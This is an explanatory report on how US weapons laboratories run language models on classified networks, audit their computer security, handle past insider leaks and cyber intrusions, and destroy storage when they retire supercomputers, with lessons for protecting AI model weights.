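Livermore's service, LLamaMe, offers open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download. A user's program sends text to the service and gets an answer back, so people, scripts and AI agents can all use the models. The default limit is 20 requests a minute. The laboratory opened the service to some users on the unclassified side in September 2024 and on the classified side in April 2025 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2025).

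By May 2026, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had announced six models for the classified side:

| Model | Developer | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 2 Nvidia H100s |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 1 Nvidia H100 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | Microsoft researchers, from a Mistral model | 1 Nvidia H100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b | Meta and OpenAI | 24 AMD MI250s, apparently shared |

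That is 28 accelerators, compared with about 44,000 in El Capitan. Livermore can therefore offer language models to its classified users without taking computing time from weapons simulations.

Classified users have sometimes had better hardware than their colleagues outside. In October 2025 the classified copy of Llama 3.3 70B ran on four H100s, while the Collaboration Zone's copy ran on two older A100s. *LLamaMe (LLM) API and RAGged LLaMa* (Venezuela, 2025) reports that the classified copy could handle up to 110,000 tokens at once and the other copy up to 64,000. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and 110,000 tokens is roughly 80,000 words.

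Users on the unclassified side have a wider choice of models than those on the classified side. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also gives them access to recent commercial models from companies such as OpenAI, with a budget of $500 a year per user. They may enter controlled unclassified information but nothing classified. The laboratory offers GitLab Duo, an AI assistant for programmers, only in its two unclassified zones.

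Anyone can download LLamaMe's weights, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing them. The main danger with an open-weight model is malicious code in the file, and the risk depends on the format. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory rates PyTorch's `.pt` files as high risk and `safetensors` files, which store the weights without executable code, as low risk.

LLamaMe is good evidence that staff can install, update and run language models behind an air gap. It provides little evidence about how an AI company could protect its own weights, which would be worth stealing.

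### How long models take to arrive

Livermore doesn't publish exact installation dates, but Venezuela's slides of 14 October 2025 and the later announcement narrow them down. On 14 October, the classified side had only Llama 3.3 70B. The center planned to add gpt-oss-120b and was asking users to suggest other models.

| Model | Public release | Arrival on the classified side | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
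| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | April to October 2025 | 4–10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | October 2025 to May 2026 | 6–14 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | October 2025 to May 2026 | 2–10 |
| o3, on Venado | April 2025 | by late August 2025 | at most 4½ |

The air gap probably explains only a small part of these delays. Llama 3.3 70B is 140 gigabytes, well within the one-way link's limit of a terabyte. At 1 gigabit a second, it would cross in about 19 minutes.

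Users of Livermore's unclassified systems also had to wait for models. In October 2025, more than two months after gpt-oss-120b was released, the laboratory was still only planning to offer it on those systems. It later announced the model for its two unclassified zones, and two bulletins after that it announced a larger selection for the classified side. Most of the wait therefore seems to come from choosing models, checking them and finding hardware to run them on, which the computing center has to do for every zone.

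The comparison with o3 also suggests that a project's priority affects deployment time more than the classified network does. OpenAI's model had the backing of a laboratory director and a large company, and it reached classified users within four and a half months even though its weights needed an armed escort. Livermore could download its open-weight models freely and may still have taken longer.

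A wait of four to ten months is tolerable for a weapons designer who wants help with old reports. It would seriously handicap an AI company's own researchers if they had to wait that long for outside models and tools, though they would not face the same wait for models they trained inside the isolated network.

### Searching secret documents without training on them

A model can answer questions about secret documents without any training on them. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation:

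1. Software splits the documents into passages and uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.
3. It adds those passages to the question and sends everything to the language model.

The language model's weights don't change, so they contain no secrets afterwards. If staff remove a document from the collection, the model will no longer draw on it. This suits a classified network, because the software can limit each search to the documents that the user has a need to know. If the laboratory fine-tuned the model on the whole collection, any user might be able to extract something they had no right to see.

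Livermore has built a tool of this kind, RAGged LLaMa, which can run offline. Venezuela lists LLamaMe and Venado among the services it can connect to, so a Livermore researcher might eventually use it to query OpenAI's model at Los Alamos. One of the six models on Livermore's classified side, e5-mistral, is an embedding model, which suggests that people there are already setting up searches of classified documents.

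### Evidence of training on classified data

Westlund's slides describe accelerators, specialized AI chips and ready-made software that Livermore's users can use to "train or fine-tune AI models on unique lab data". The slides don't limit this to unclassified data, and PyTorch runs on El Capitan, so the laboratory has the means to train models on the classified side. However, the slides include no example of a model trained there.

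Vox comes closest to reporting training. Its article calls the information from the more than 1,000 US nuclear tests "training data for artificial intelligence" that can help keep the weapons working, but it doesn't identify a model or explain the method. The laboratory could be fine-tuning a language model on the test reports, training a much smaller network to predict one measurement from another, or using retrieval, which a journalist might reasonably describe as training.

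The three laboratories have also built a prototype for federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering the data in one place. Typically, each site trains a copy on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to be combined with those from the other sites. Sandia National Laboratories' *AI and Computing* reports that the prototype worked and that the data were "not easily shareable", which could mean they were classified, commercially sensitive or personal. Federated learning would not remove the classification problem, because changes to the weights can reveal something about the training data.

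Other AI training at the laboratories was unclassified or has no clear connection to a classified network. Los Alamos trained its models of atomic forces on Venado during the machine's unclassified year. In May 2025, Los Alamos described a plan to combine AI agents with several of its own foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. A researcher called the goal "a ChatGPT for science".

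The laboratories have little reason to train a general language model from scratch when they can bring in a commercial one. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told Vox that on AI "we find ourselves not in a leadership role". Earlier generations of computing often began with government money and reached companies later, but the laboratories are adapting language models that companies first built for the public.

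Running a finished model is also a poor test of whether a site could train one. An operator can run many separate copies of a model, and if one fails, the others keep running. Training a large model requires thousands of accelerators to work together for weeks or months, and a fault in one can stop all of them. The laboratories' large simulations have a similar weakness, so they are better evidence of whether a site could handle such faults than the chatbot on Venado is.

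### El Capitan and the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a federal program to speed up science with AI, begun by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Energy Department leads it and plans to link the national laboratories' supercomputers with AI tools. By October 2026, the program's first year of awards covered 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

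Much of this work is civilian, even at the weapons laboratories. In July, Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* that the two laboratories were to lead 13 projects in subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

The best-documented example from the weapons program is Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle. NNSA (2026) called it the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform. Engineers used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to design and build the vehicle, then dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah in May 2026. NNSA reported that designing and building it took a seventh of the time and a fifteenth of the money that traditional manufacturing would have needed.

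The designers used both Venado and El Capitan. Since both machines were on classified networks by the time Genesis began, at least some of the design work must have taken place on those networks. But NNSA doesn't separate the contribution of AI from those of simulation and 3D printing, so the savings can't be credited to AI alone. It also doesn't explain what each computer did. El Capitan may have run only conventional simulations while the AI model ran on Venado.

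More classified Genesis work is due to follow in the Secret Restricted Data cloud, which NNSA announced six days after Aires Tide. Westlund's diagram suggests where this could lead at Livermore, showing a container for Genesis Mission agents alongside language models, the Flux scheduler, the laboratory's storage and its additive manufacturing tools. An agent with these connections could submit a simulation, read the result and prepare a part for printing. It would also have more ways to do damage than a chatbot, so Livermore's limits on what AI tools may do would matter more.

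## What audits and past breaches show

Nobody has publicly reported a theft of files over the internet from the laboratories' classified supercomputers, but staff with valid access have taken secrets out of the classified side at Los Alamos at least twice. Public evidence for both statements is limited because the government keeps secret most of what it learns about its classified computers.

### Who checks the laboratories

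Four bodies do most of the auditing. All have cleared staff, so they can examine classified systems, but some publish much more than others.

| Body | Works for | Main work on computer security | What the public usually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA field offices | NNSA | Oversee the contractor at each site | Little technical detail |
| Office of Enterprise Assessments | Secretary of Energy | Inspects and tests networks, including classified ones | Almost nothing on classified networks |
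| DOE Inspector General | The department and Congress | Reviews unclassified systems every year, and investigates particular incidents | Summaries without site names or technical details |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress | Reviews programs that Congress asks about | Full reports, except for secret or sensitive parts |

The law accounts for much of this pattern. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires the Inspector General to evaluate DOE's unclassified cybersecurity every year. For national security systems, it lets the head of the agency choose the evaluator, and DOE uses Enterprise Assessments. The yearly reports that outsiders can read therefore cover DOE's unclassified systems rather than the ones that hold nuclear secrets.

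The few inspection results that become public may be better than average, because a contractor has a reason to publicize a good result and none to publicize a bad one. For example, the company that runs Livermore announced that a new inspection had confirmed better security since a disastrous review in April 2008. George Lobsenz, a trade reporter, described the announcement as a striking departure from the department's usual secrecy.

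### GAO's review of 2022

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) is the broadest public review of computer security at the weapons sites. It covers NNSA and the seven contractors that run its eight laboratories and plants. The Senate requested the review in a classified annex to a committee report.

GAO chose six basic practices from federal rules and checked whether NNSA and its contractors followed them. The table gives the results for what GAO calls "traditional IT", which includes the supercomputers.

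| Practice | NNSA | Contractors that fully followed it (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility for managing risk | Fully | 2 |
| Keep a strategy for managing risk | Fully | 4 |
| Keep policies and plans up to date | Partly | 7 |
| Assess risks across the organization | Fully | 7 |
| List controls that several systems can share | Fully | 7 |
| Keep a strategy for continuous monitoring | Partly | 0 |

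The last row matters most for a classified machine, because monitoring is the main way to catch someone who has a valid login. NNSA's strategy lacked four of the seven elements that federal guidance calls for, including a defined approach to checking controls continuously. Two of the contractors covered fewer than half of the elements. NNSA officials blamed competing priorities and staff shortages.

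NNSA had also let its main cybersecurity directive go out of date. It was supposed to review the 2017 directive within three years, but it postponed the new version from December 2020 to mid-2021, then to December 2021 and June 2022, and issued it in September 2024.

The results were worse for "operational technology", the computers that control machinery and buildings. NNSA had not fully adopted any of the six practices there and was still writing guidance for its contractors. An attacker who wanted to stop a supercomputer by disabling its cooling would target these computers.

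Subcontractors, some of which help install new supercomputers, were another weak point. Three of the seven contractors didn't think their contracts made them responsible for overseeing their subcontractors' cybersecurity, although NNSA's directive required it. GAO cites press reports that one subcontractor, Sol Oriens, suffered a ransomware attack in May 2021. The attackers posted invoices for NNSA contracts and descriptions of research projects. The company said it had no indication that the incident involved classified information.

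NNSA agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations, but a later GAO report found that it had not fully carried out any of them by May 2023. By October 2025, GAO had closed all nine as implemented. For most of them, the evidence was a new document, such as the revised directive or a revised program plan.

GAO had reached its original findings in much the same way, by reading documents and interviewing officials, and didn't try to break into anything. The review therefore shows that NNSA's paperwork had gaps, which NNSA later filled, but not whether a spy with an account on Sierra would have been caught in 2022 or whether one on El Capitan would be caught now.

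### Recent findings on unclassified systems

The DOE Inspector General's staff do test computers directly, and their results are less reassuring. Their report *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025) covers 29 locations, including NNSA sites, that they examined in fiscal year 2024. DOE had closed only 19 of 63 earlier recommendations, and the Inspector General made 79 new ones during the year.

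At one location, 58 of the 62 workstations that the testers examined ran software that its maker no longer supported. At another, the testers found more than 510 weaknesses from missing updates on 10 of the 15 servers they tested in 2023, and 660 on 17 of 18 when they returned to check on the problem in 2024. Three locations had no adequate process to keep counterfeit parts out of their systems. Three sites asked the testers not to come back that year because the sites had not finished fixing the earlier problems.

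The next year's results look similar. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) counts 33 findings for fiscal year 2025, 13 of which repeated findings from earlier years. Managers at two locations rejected nine of the 73 recommendations, but the Inspector General kept those nine open.

The public versions of the audits don't name the locations, so nobody outside the government can use them to judge a particular laboratory. The worst results could come from Los Alamos or from a small office that has nothing to do with weapons.

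Two other reviews from 2026 looked at management. The accounting firm KPMG carried out one of them, *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), which the Inspector General issued on 28 May. Only a summary is public. KPMG found outdated contracts and policies, no complete department-wide inventory of information systems, and a need for DOE to do more to verify the data that its offices and sites report to headquarters. This last finding bears on the worry that federal officials depend on contractors to report on themselves. DOE accepted all 11 recommendations.

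In the second review, *The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary to Implement the Cybersecurity Information* (2026), the Inspector General found in March that DOE had complied with a 2015 law on sharing warnings about cyberattacks.

In December 2025, the Inspector General warned that DOE had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. By then, language models had been running on classified networks at Livermore and Los Alamos for months.

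This is only indirect evidence about the classified side, where the rules are stricter. But the same companies run both sides, and a site that can't keep its office computers patched may have similar trouble with its classified ones. An intruder who controlled a programmer's unclassified workstation could also tamper with code that the programmer later sent across the one-way link.

### The best public evidence on a classified network

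GAO published a much more direct review of a classified network in 2009, after several security failures at Los Alamos. Defense Daily quotes its main conclusion. The laboratory had taken steps to protect the network, but weaknesses remained in how it:

- identified users and confirmed who they were
- decided what each user could open
- encrypted classified information
- monitored compliance with security policies
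- controlled the configuration of its software

These are the controls that have to work when the threat is already inside the air gap.

Funding was part of the problem. Lobsenz reported that Los Alamos had spent $433 million on the classified network since 2001, but only about a tenth of that, roughly $43 million, went to its core cybersecurity program. The laboratory could spend heavily on the network and still neglect the routine work of checking accounts and reading logs.

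These findings are 17 years old. Los Alamos has replaced its supercomputers since then, and the current DOE rules on encryption and logins are much newer. Nobody has published a comparable review of the classified network that Venado and Crossroads now use, so outsiders can't tell how many of the weaknesses remain.

### Four cases at Los Alamos

Wen Ho Lee, who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos, copied large parts of them in 1993 and 1994 from the classified part of the laboratory's network to the open part, and from there to tapes. He made another tape in 1997. The FBI discovered this in 1999 while investigating him over a suspected leak of warhead secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with giving secrets to anyone. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, for unlawfully retaining national defense information. The government never recovered several of the tapes, which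 Lee said he had thrown away.

The boundary inside the network failed because a user with access to both parts could move a file to the open one by declaring it unclassified, without anyone else's approval. The codes then stayed for years on a system that people could log in to from outside the laboratory. In April 1999, DOE stopped classified computing at all three weapons laboratories for about two weeks and tightened the controls on moving files. Livermore now requires two classifiers to read an outgoing file, which addresses the lack of a second check.

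In May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff went to secure two hard drives and couldn't find them. The drives belonged to an emergency team that would deal with a stolen or improvised nuclear weapon, and held information on how to disable such devices. The laboratory took more than three weeks to tell DOE. The drives turned up in June behind a copying machine, in an area searchers had already checked. Investigators found no evidence of spying but never publicly established who had put the drives there.

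The failure here was in tracking storage media. During the 1990s DOE had stopped requiring sites to keep a running inventory of most Secret material, and people could take the drives from the vault without signing for them. After the incident, DOE brought back closer tracking of media holding large collections of weapons information and stricter records of who entered the vaults.

In July 2004 Los Alamos took an inventory and could not find two disks. The laboratory's director halted nearly all work, and some groups didn't fully resume for months. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed and were listed only because someone had entered unused bar-code labels in the inventory. GAO later reported estimates of the shutdown's cost that ranged from about $120 million to $370 million.

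When an inventory contains false entries, nobody can tell a clerical error from a theft. The case gave new urgency to a plan that the energy secretary had announced two months earlier, to replace classified desktop computers with diskless workstations. A diskless workstation has no drive of its own, so it starts up over the network and keeps every file on a central server in a guarded room. Staff then have far fewer disks to number and lock up, and fewer can go missing.

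In October 2006, local police answering a call at a trailer home in Los Alamos found classified documents on paper and USB drives. A woman who had worked for a subcontractor, scanning old weapons documents into an electronic archive, had taken them home. She had a clearance and a legitimate reason to handle the files at work.

The Inspector General's inquiry found that Los Alamos had left ports open on some classified computers, contrary to policy, and had given some people access to classified equipment they weren't entitled to. Afterwards the laboratory blocked ports and put more of its classified work on diskless machines. NNSA proposed a $3 million penalty against the University of California, which had managed the laboratory until a few months before the discovery.

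### Portable devices and trusted people

People also repeatedly took unauthorized laptops into a restricted area at Y-12, the NNSA plant in Tennessee that handles highly enriched uranium, according to Lobsenz in *DoE IG Reveals Laptop Lapses At Y-12 Plant*. The Inspector General found no sign that classified information had been lost, but the plant's operator had failed to report the problem promptly.

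Diskless workstations and blocked ports make it harder to leave with a large file, but they don't stop someone from photographing a screen or remembering a number. DOE also runs an insider threat program to spot employees who might misuse their access. In 2023, GAO called for the department to implement the program fully. DOE has since revised its order on the program, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025).

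The Department of Energy's *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting* shows that on 1 October 2025, GAO still counted four of its insider threat recommendations as open, although DOE considered its work on all four finished. In July 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) highlighted three other areas for the energy secretary's attention and no longer highlighted insider threats. That may mean DOE has made progress, or only that GAO thinks other problems are more expensive. DOE still had 270 open recommendations of all kinds.

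### The SharePoint intrusion of July 2025

Outsiders have broken into NNSA's computers over the internet, most recently through SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. In July 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in the version that organizations run on their own servers, before Microsoft had a working fix. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Energy Security Monitor Vol. 1 No. 2* reported that Microsoft had identified three Chinese groups, which had been exploiting SharePoint flaws since as early as 7 July. ProPublica reported that the victims included hundreds of companies and government agencies, and found that Microsoft had an engineering team in China maintaining the software.

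The Microsoft SharePoint attack began to affect DOE, including NNSA, on 18 July. According to Cyber Daily, the department's press secretary, Ben Dietderich, said the effect was minimal because DOE mostly used Microsoft's cloud service. A small number of systems needed restoring. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites an unnamed person who said that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised.

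One of the victims was the Kansas City plant, which makes most of the non-nuclear parts for US weapons. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, a summary of reporting by CSO Online, dates the intrusion to August and leaves open whether the attackers were Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals. That date is hard to reconcile with DOE's account, unless there was a second intrusion.

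None of these accounts names the networks involved. The networks were almost certainly unclassified, because the attackers had to reach a SharePoint server over the internet, and NNSA's classified networks are not connected to the internet. But the statement that "no classified information is known to have been compromised" does not rule out that a classified network was affected. The National CIO Review's *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility* describes an air gap at the plant only as likely. It also notes that unclassified specifications can reveal much about how the weapons are made.

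Officials gave similar assurances after two earlier incidents. In December 2020, *U.S. nuclear weapons agency hacked by suspected Russians* (Turton, Riley and Jacobs, 2020) reported that NNSA was among the victims of a campaign that the government later attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers had hidden code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a network management program. DOE said at the time that the code had reached only its business networks. Later, after hackers sent deceptive emails to scientists at national laboratories, an NNSA spokesperson told FedTech (2023) that there was "no evidence" of any effect on the agency's networks.

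The SharePoint case is reasonable evidence that an air gap protects against mass attacks, because an attacker abroad with only an internet connection could not have used the same flaw on a classified server. It is poor evidence of how well an air gap would protect against a spy service that targeted El Capitan specifically and was willing to spend years recruiting an insider.

### How much the absence of a known theft proves

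A clean public record proves little by itself. If remote thefts happen at random and at a steady rate, 25 years without one rules out, at the 95% confidence level, only rates above about one theft every eight years. That calculation assumes that every theft becomes public. Nobody outside the government has good estimates of how many thefts are detected or disclosed, but if, for example, the laboratories detected half of all thefts and the government disclosed half of those, the same record would be compatible with a theft about every two years.

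The way the Los Alamos cases came to light suggests that detection was poor. Lee's copying went unnoticed for about five years, until an investigation of something else uncovered it. A wildfire led staff to look for the hard drives, and the police found the files in the trailer by chance. No monitoring system on the classified network raised the alarm in any of these cases. Only the 2004 case, a false alarm, began with a routine inventory. Monitoring has presumably improved since then, but it was still the weakest item in GAO's 2022 review of the contractors.

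Disclosure is also slow. In 2008 an infected USB drive introduced malicious code to classified US military networks, where it spread undetected for a time. The Pentagon did not officially confirm this until 2010, when the deputy defense secretary, William Lynn, described it in an article. A weapons laboratory would have at least as much reason to keep a similar breach secret.

The government sometimes knows that a secret has leaked but not how. US intelligence agencies concluded in 1999 that China had obtained design information on several American warheads by espionage. The FBI's suspicion of Lee came out of that inquiry, which never publicly established the source. Many people at laboratories, military offices and contractors had access to the same information.

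For similar reasons, the evidence that people and portable media are the weak points is less solid than it looks. The known cases are bound to over-represent losses that someone can discover by chance, such as a disk missing from a shelf or a document that police find in a trailer. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the loss is harder to notice.

The better argument for isolation is that an air gap blocks the method used against SharePoint and SolarWinds customers, which is true whatever the public record contains. It does not remove the risk from cleared employees, who were at the center of both confirmed removals of classified material at Los Alamos.

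That remaining risk is larger for an AI company in one respect, because portable drives can now copy far more data in less time. The files in the Lee case came to less than a gigabyte, and he spent many hours copying them to tape. A pocket-sized drive that writes 500 megabytes a second could copy all 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model in about 67 minutes. A company that isolated its cluster but left one working port on a machine that could read the weights would repeat the mistake of 2006 with a far more valuable file.

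## Retiring a machine and destroying its storage

Sierra still worked when Livermore switched it off on 30 September 2025, and its disks still held files from classified calculations. Anyone who took those disks would not have needed to cross the air gap to get the files, so the last step in retiring a classified machine is to make its storage unreadable.

### Why laboratories switch off working machines

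Supercomputers usually become too expensive to keep before they wear out. Los Alamos retired Roadrunner, the first computer to exceed a petaflop/s, in March 2013, less than five years after it topped the world ranking. It had cost $120 million and was still one of the 22 fastest machines, but it used too much energy, according to AIwire's *The End of the Line for Roadrunner* (2013). Sequoia lasted eight years and was still 12th in the ranking when Livermore retired it because, as the laboratory said in a statement quoted by HPCwire, "we need the floor space for El Capitan."

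Sierra had the same problem as Roadrunner. At El Capitan's efficiency, the benchmark work for which Sierra needed 7.4 megawatts takes about 1.6.

A supercomputer's storage can fail before the computer does. Oak Ridge had to replace Alpine, the failing disk storage of Sierra's unclassified counterpart Summit, to keep Summit running through most of 2024, a year longer than planned.

### From the first notice to the recycler

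A retirement typically goes in this order:

1. The computing center announces the shutdown date.
2. Users copy the files they need to another file system or to the long-term archive.
3. Staff stop replacing failed parts that the machine can do without.
4. They shut down the computer but keep its file system readable for a few more weeks.
5. They remove every disk, flash drive and other part that keeps data without power.
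6. They sanitize or destroy these parts and record what they did.
7. A responsible official decides that the remains are no longer classified.
8. A recycler takes the metal and circuit boards.

Livermore's notices to users give the shutdown date, a later date for the end of the file system, and instructions for copying files. The laboratory announced Sequoia's retirement on 28 September 2019. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sequoia, Grove and Max Retirements* (2019) set the shutdown for 31 January 2020 and the end of the file system for 1 March. It recommended a transfer tool that could resume roughly where it had left off after "the inevitable failures that will occur".

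Sequoia had 55 petabytes of disk storage. Copying all of it in the 30 days between the two dates would have required a steady 21 gigabytes per second, so users had to start early or decide what to leave behind. They can usually leave a lot, because much of what a simulation writes is intermediate output that nobody needs again.

Livermore retired Sierra the same way, shutting it down together with its two open counterparts, Lassen and RZAnsel, and keeping their file systems until 3 November. During October, users could reach their files through separate clusters, a classified one for Sierra's data and open ones for the rest. The laboratory left it to users to move anything they wanted to keep. With less than three weeks left, Gonsiorowski was still urging them to "Move your data asap!" The notices for both machines do not cover what happened to the disks after the file systems were lost.

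Retiring a machine doesn't reduce the number of secrets a laboratory has to guard, because the laboratory moves the important files to its archive or to the next machine. The archive's tapes will eventually need to be destroyed too.

### Clearing, purging and destroying

The Department of Energy's *Media Sanitization Manual* (2008) distinguishes three levels of sanitization. **Clearing** protects data against someone who attacks the drive with software from a keyboard, and is usually done by overwriting. **Purging** also protects it against a laboratory with special equipment. **Destroying** makes the medium unusable and the data virtually impossible, or far too expensive, to recover.

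That manual allowed a site to purge a classified hard disk by overwriting it twice with random-looking data and once with a fixed pattern. People who had not done the purging then had to check at least 5% of the purged media. The site could reuse the disk on an unclassified system if it documented the need and analyzed the risks and costs, but it could not sell the disk or give it away. The site had to destroy any disk with bad sectors, areas the drive can no longer write to and where old data may survive.

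The Department of Energy (DOE) cancelled the manual in May 2011. DOE's current cybersecurity order, 205.1D, has no table of approved methods in its main text. The order applies national rules to classified systems, and those rules defer to National Security Agency (NSA) standards for sanitizing classified media. NNSA's directive SD 205.1A and DOE's rules on protecting classified information also apply at the weapons laboratories. Each laboratory sets out the exact steps in its own security plan, which is not public.

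The best public guide to current practice is therefore NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026). The manual binds only NSA and its contractors, but NSA's equipment lists apply more widely. Since 2011, a Defense Department checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025) has allowed only equipment on those lists to be used to destroy classified information.

| Medium | Methods in NSA's manual |
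|---|---|
| Magnetic tape | Degauss, break into pieces of about 2 millimeters, or burn above 650°C |
| Ordinary hard disk | Degauss and then bend the platters, disintegrate, or burn above 670°C |
| Hybrid disk, which also contains flash | Disintegrate, burn above 670°C, or separate the circuit board and treat it as flash |
| Heat-assisted hard disk | Burn above 670°C |
| Flash drives and other solid-state storage | Disintegrate, or burn above 500°C |
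| Volatile memory (DRAM and SRAM) | Remove all power, including backup batteries, for at least an hour |

Degaussing exposes a disk or tape to a magnetic field strong enough to erase the recorded pattern. It does not erase flash memory, which stores data as electric charge. NSA's quarterly lists of approved equipment can add other methods.

The manual does not list overwriting as a way to sanitize any of these media. On a flash drive, for example, an overwrite may miss old copies of the data because the drive spreads its writes over more cells than the user can address. For hard disks, NSA warns that some methods it once accepted are no longer sufficient.

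Staff also have to know what kind of storage they are destroying, because some hard disks and flash drives look the same from outside. Disks made for data centers after 2012 may be hybrids, which also contain flash memory, and those made after 2020 may use heat-assisted recording, in which a laser warms the surface during writing. A laboratory that buys heat-assisted disks today will need a suitable furnace or another approved machine when it retires them.

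Volatile memory is the main exception to destruction, because it loses its contents without power and still works afterwards. Most of the memory next to a supercomputer's processors is volatile. But El Capitan's rabbit storage units contain flash drives, which NSA's rules would require the laboratory to disintegrate or burn.

After sanitization, the owner weighs the remaining risk and decides whether to treat the remains as unclassified, a step NSA calls administrative declassification. NSA tells its staff to destroy media in bulk where they can and to mix the debris, which makes the pieces of any one drive harder to pick out. The remains can then go to a recycler.

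### How long it takes to destroy 32,494 drives

Oak Ridge's destruction of the drives in its Alpine storage system gives a good idea of the labor involved, although Alpine held no classified data. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, Alpine was a 250-petabyte system with 32,494 hard drives in 40 cabinets. Staff removed every drive by hand and took the drives in locked bins to a secure place, where a contractor fed them into a mobile shredder.

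The shredder could take a drive every ten seconds and had a theoretical capacity of 3,500 drives a day. At those rates, shredding alone took about 90 hours, spread over a little more than nine days.

A classified system of the same size would take longer. Oak Ridge's shredder cut drives into strips a few inches long, and the NSA accepts an ordinary hard-drive shredder only for drives that have already been degaussed. The estimate below assumes a minute to remove each drive and record its serial number, and 30 seconds to degauss it.

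| Step | Seconds per drive | Hours for 32,494 drives |
|---|---|---|
| Remove and record | 60 | 542 |
| Degauss | 30 | 271 |
| Shred | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 903 |

If two people did every step together, so that each could vouch for the other, the job would take about 1,800 hours of labor in total, or roughly a year's work for one person. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $270,000, less than 0.05% of El Capitan's price. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, destroying the disks is a minor expense.

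Destroying drives can still take a long time if a laboratory organizes the work badly. In 2019 Oak Ridge's own staff spent nine months destroying about 20,000 drives from an older system called Atlas. With the contractor's shredder, the laboratory destroyed Alpine's drives and about 10,000 others in under two months, at a much lower cost. A weapons laboratory would have more trouble hiring outsiders, who would need clearances or escorts, but it could buy its own shredder, as Oak Ridge planned to do afterward.

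Accurate records matter as much as the machinery, because a mistyped serial number among 32,494 drives looks the same as a stolen drive. The 2004 false alarm at Los Alamos showed how expensive that confusion can be.

Larger drives will make the work easier because there will be fewer to destroy. About 8,300 drives of 30 terabytes each could hold 250 petabytes, not counting spare copies. But many of the largest drives now use heat-assisted recording, which makes them harder to destroy.

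### Failed parts during the machine's life

A site can't leave all of this until the machine is retired, because drives fail while it is still running. If 1.5% fail each year, a system of Alpine's size loses about 490 drives a year, or more than nine a week. A classified site has to keep them instead of returning them to the supplier under warranty, as an ordinary customer would, because a drive that has stopped accepting commands can't be overwritten but may still be readable with the right equipment.

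The laboratory therefore pays for replacements, or for a service contract that lets it keep the failed drives. At $400 a drive, replacing 490 drives a year would cost about $196,000. The laboratory must also label each failed drive and keep it in a locked container and on the inventory until someone destroys it. No public figures seem to exist for how many failed parts the weapons laboratories hold or what they spend on them.

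Repairs are a risk too, since a diagnostic tool can record data from the machine it tests. DOE requires staff to log maintenance and to use approved, controlled tools in a way that prevents unauthorized access. A supplier's engineer may have to examine a faulty part at the laboratory, with a clearance or an escort, or rely on a description of the fault.

Parts without lasting storage are easier to release. Sandia National Laboratories' *Media Sanitization* (2012) describes how the New Mexico site handled used electronics. Staff removed hard drives, overwrote them seven times, took them apart, then degaussed and shredded the platters. The slides include a question about whether so much overwriting was "over-kill". Sandia sent whole circuit boards, server blades and supercomputers away to be refurbished or recycled for their materials. That April, it also gave schools 1,358 computers without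 their hard drives.

PRObE, a program in New Mexico with Los Alamos among its partners, rebuilt some retired supercomputers so that scientists and students could use them for research. Andree Jacobson, whose organization ran it, told Route Fifty (2015) that such machines usually went to "a big chipper" and that PRObE could never accept hard drives or flash memory. Neither PRObE nor Sandia specified whether any of the processor boards came from classified networks, so the two cases show only that weapons laboratories have released such boards and kept the storage.

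### Returning and reselling AI accelerators

The same division would suit an AI company with an isolated cluster. Destroying its disks would hardly change its costs, because large data centers already destroy theirs. A report summarized on Slashdot cites an industry group's estimate that 90% of the hard drives that data centers remove are destroyed, and one disposal company was shredding five million drives for a single customer.

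Accelerators are worth far more. Suppose a company has 100,000 of them, which cost $30,000 each, and 2% fail each year and need replacing. If it can't return any under warranty, it loses $60 million a year. If it could sell the rest for a fifth of their original price when it retires them, destroying them would lose it almost $600 million more. These figures are only illustrative, but they put the cost of giving up the accelerators at hundreds of times the cost of the labor to shred disks.

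An accelerator keeps model weights in DRAM while it works, and under NSA's rules DRAM is sanitized after an hour without power. But the board normally also has small chips that keep firmware, settings or error records when the power is off. NSA would require the owner to disintegrate or burn these chips, leaving a board that the supplier can't easily test and nobody wants to buy. NSA advises owners who can't identify the memory in a device to ask the manufacturer for a "statement of volatility".

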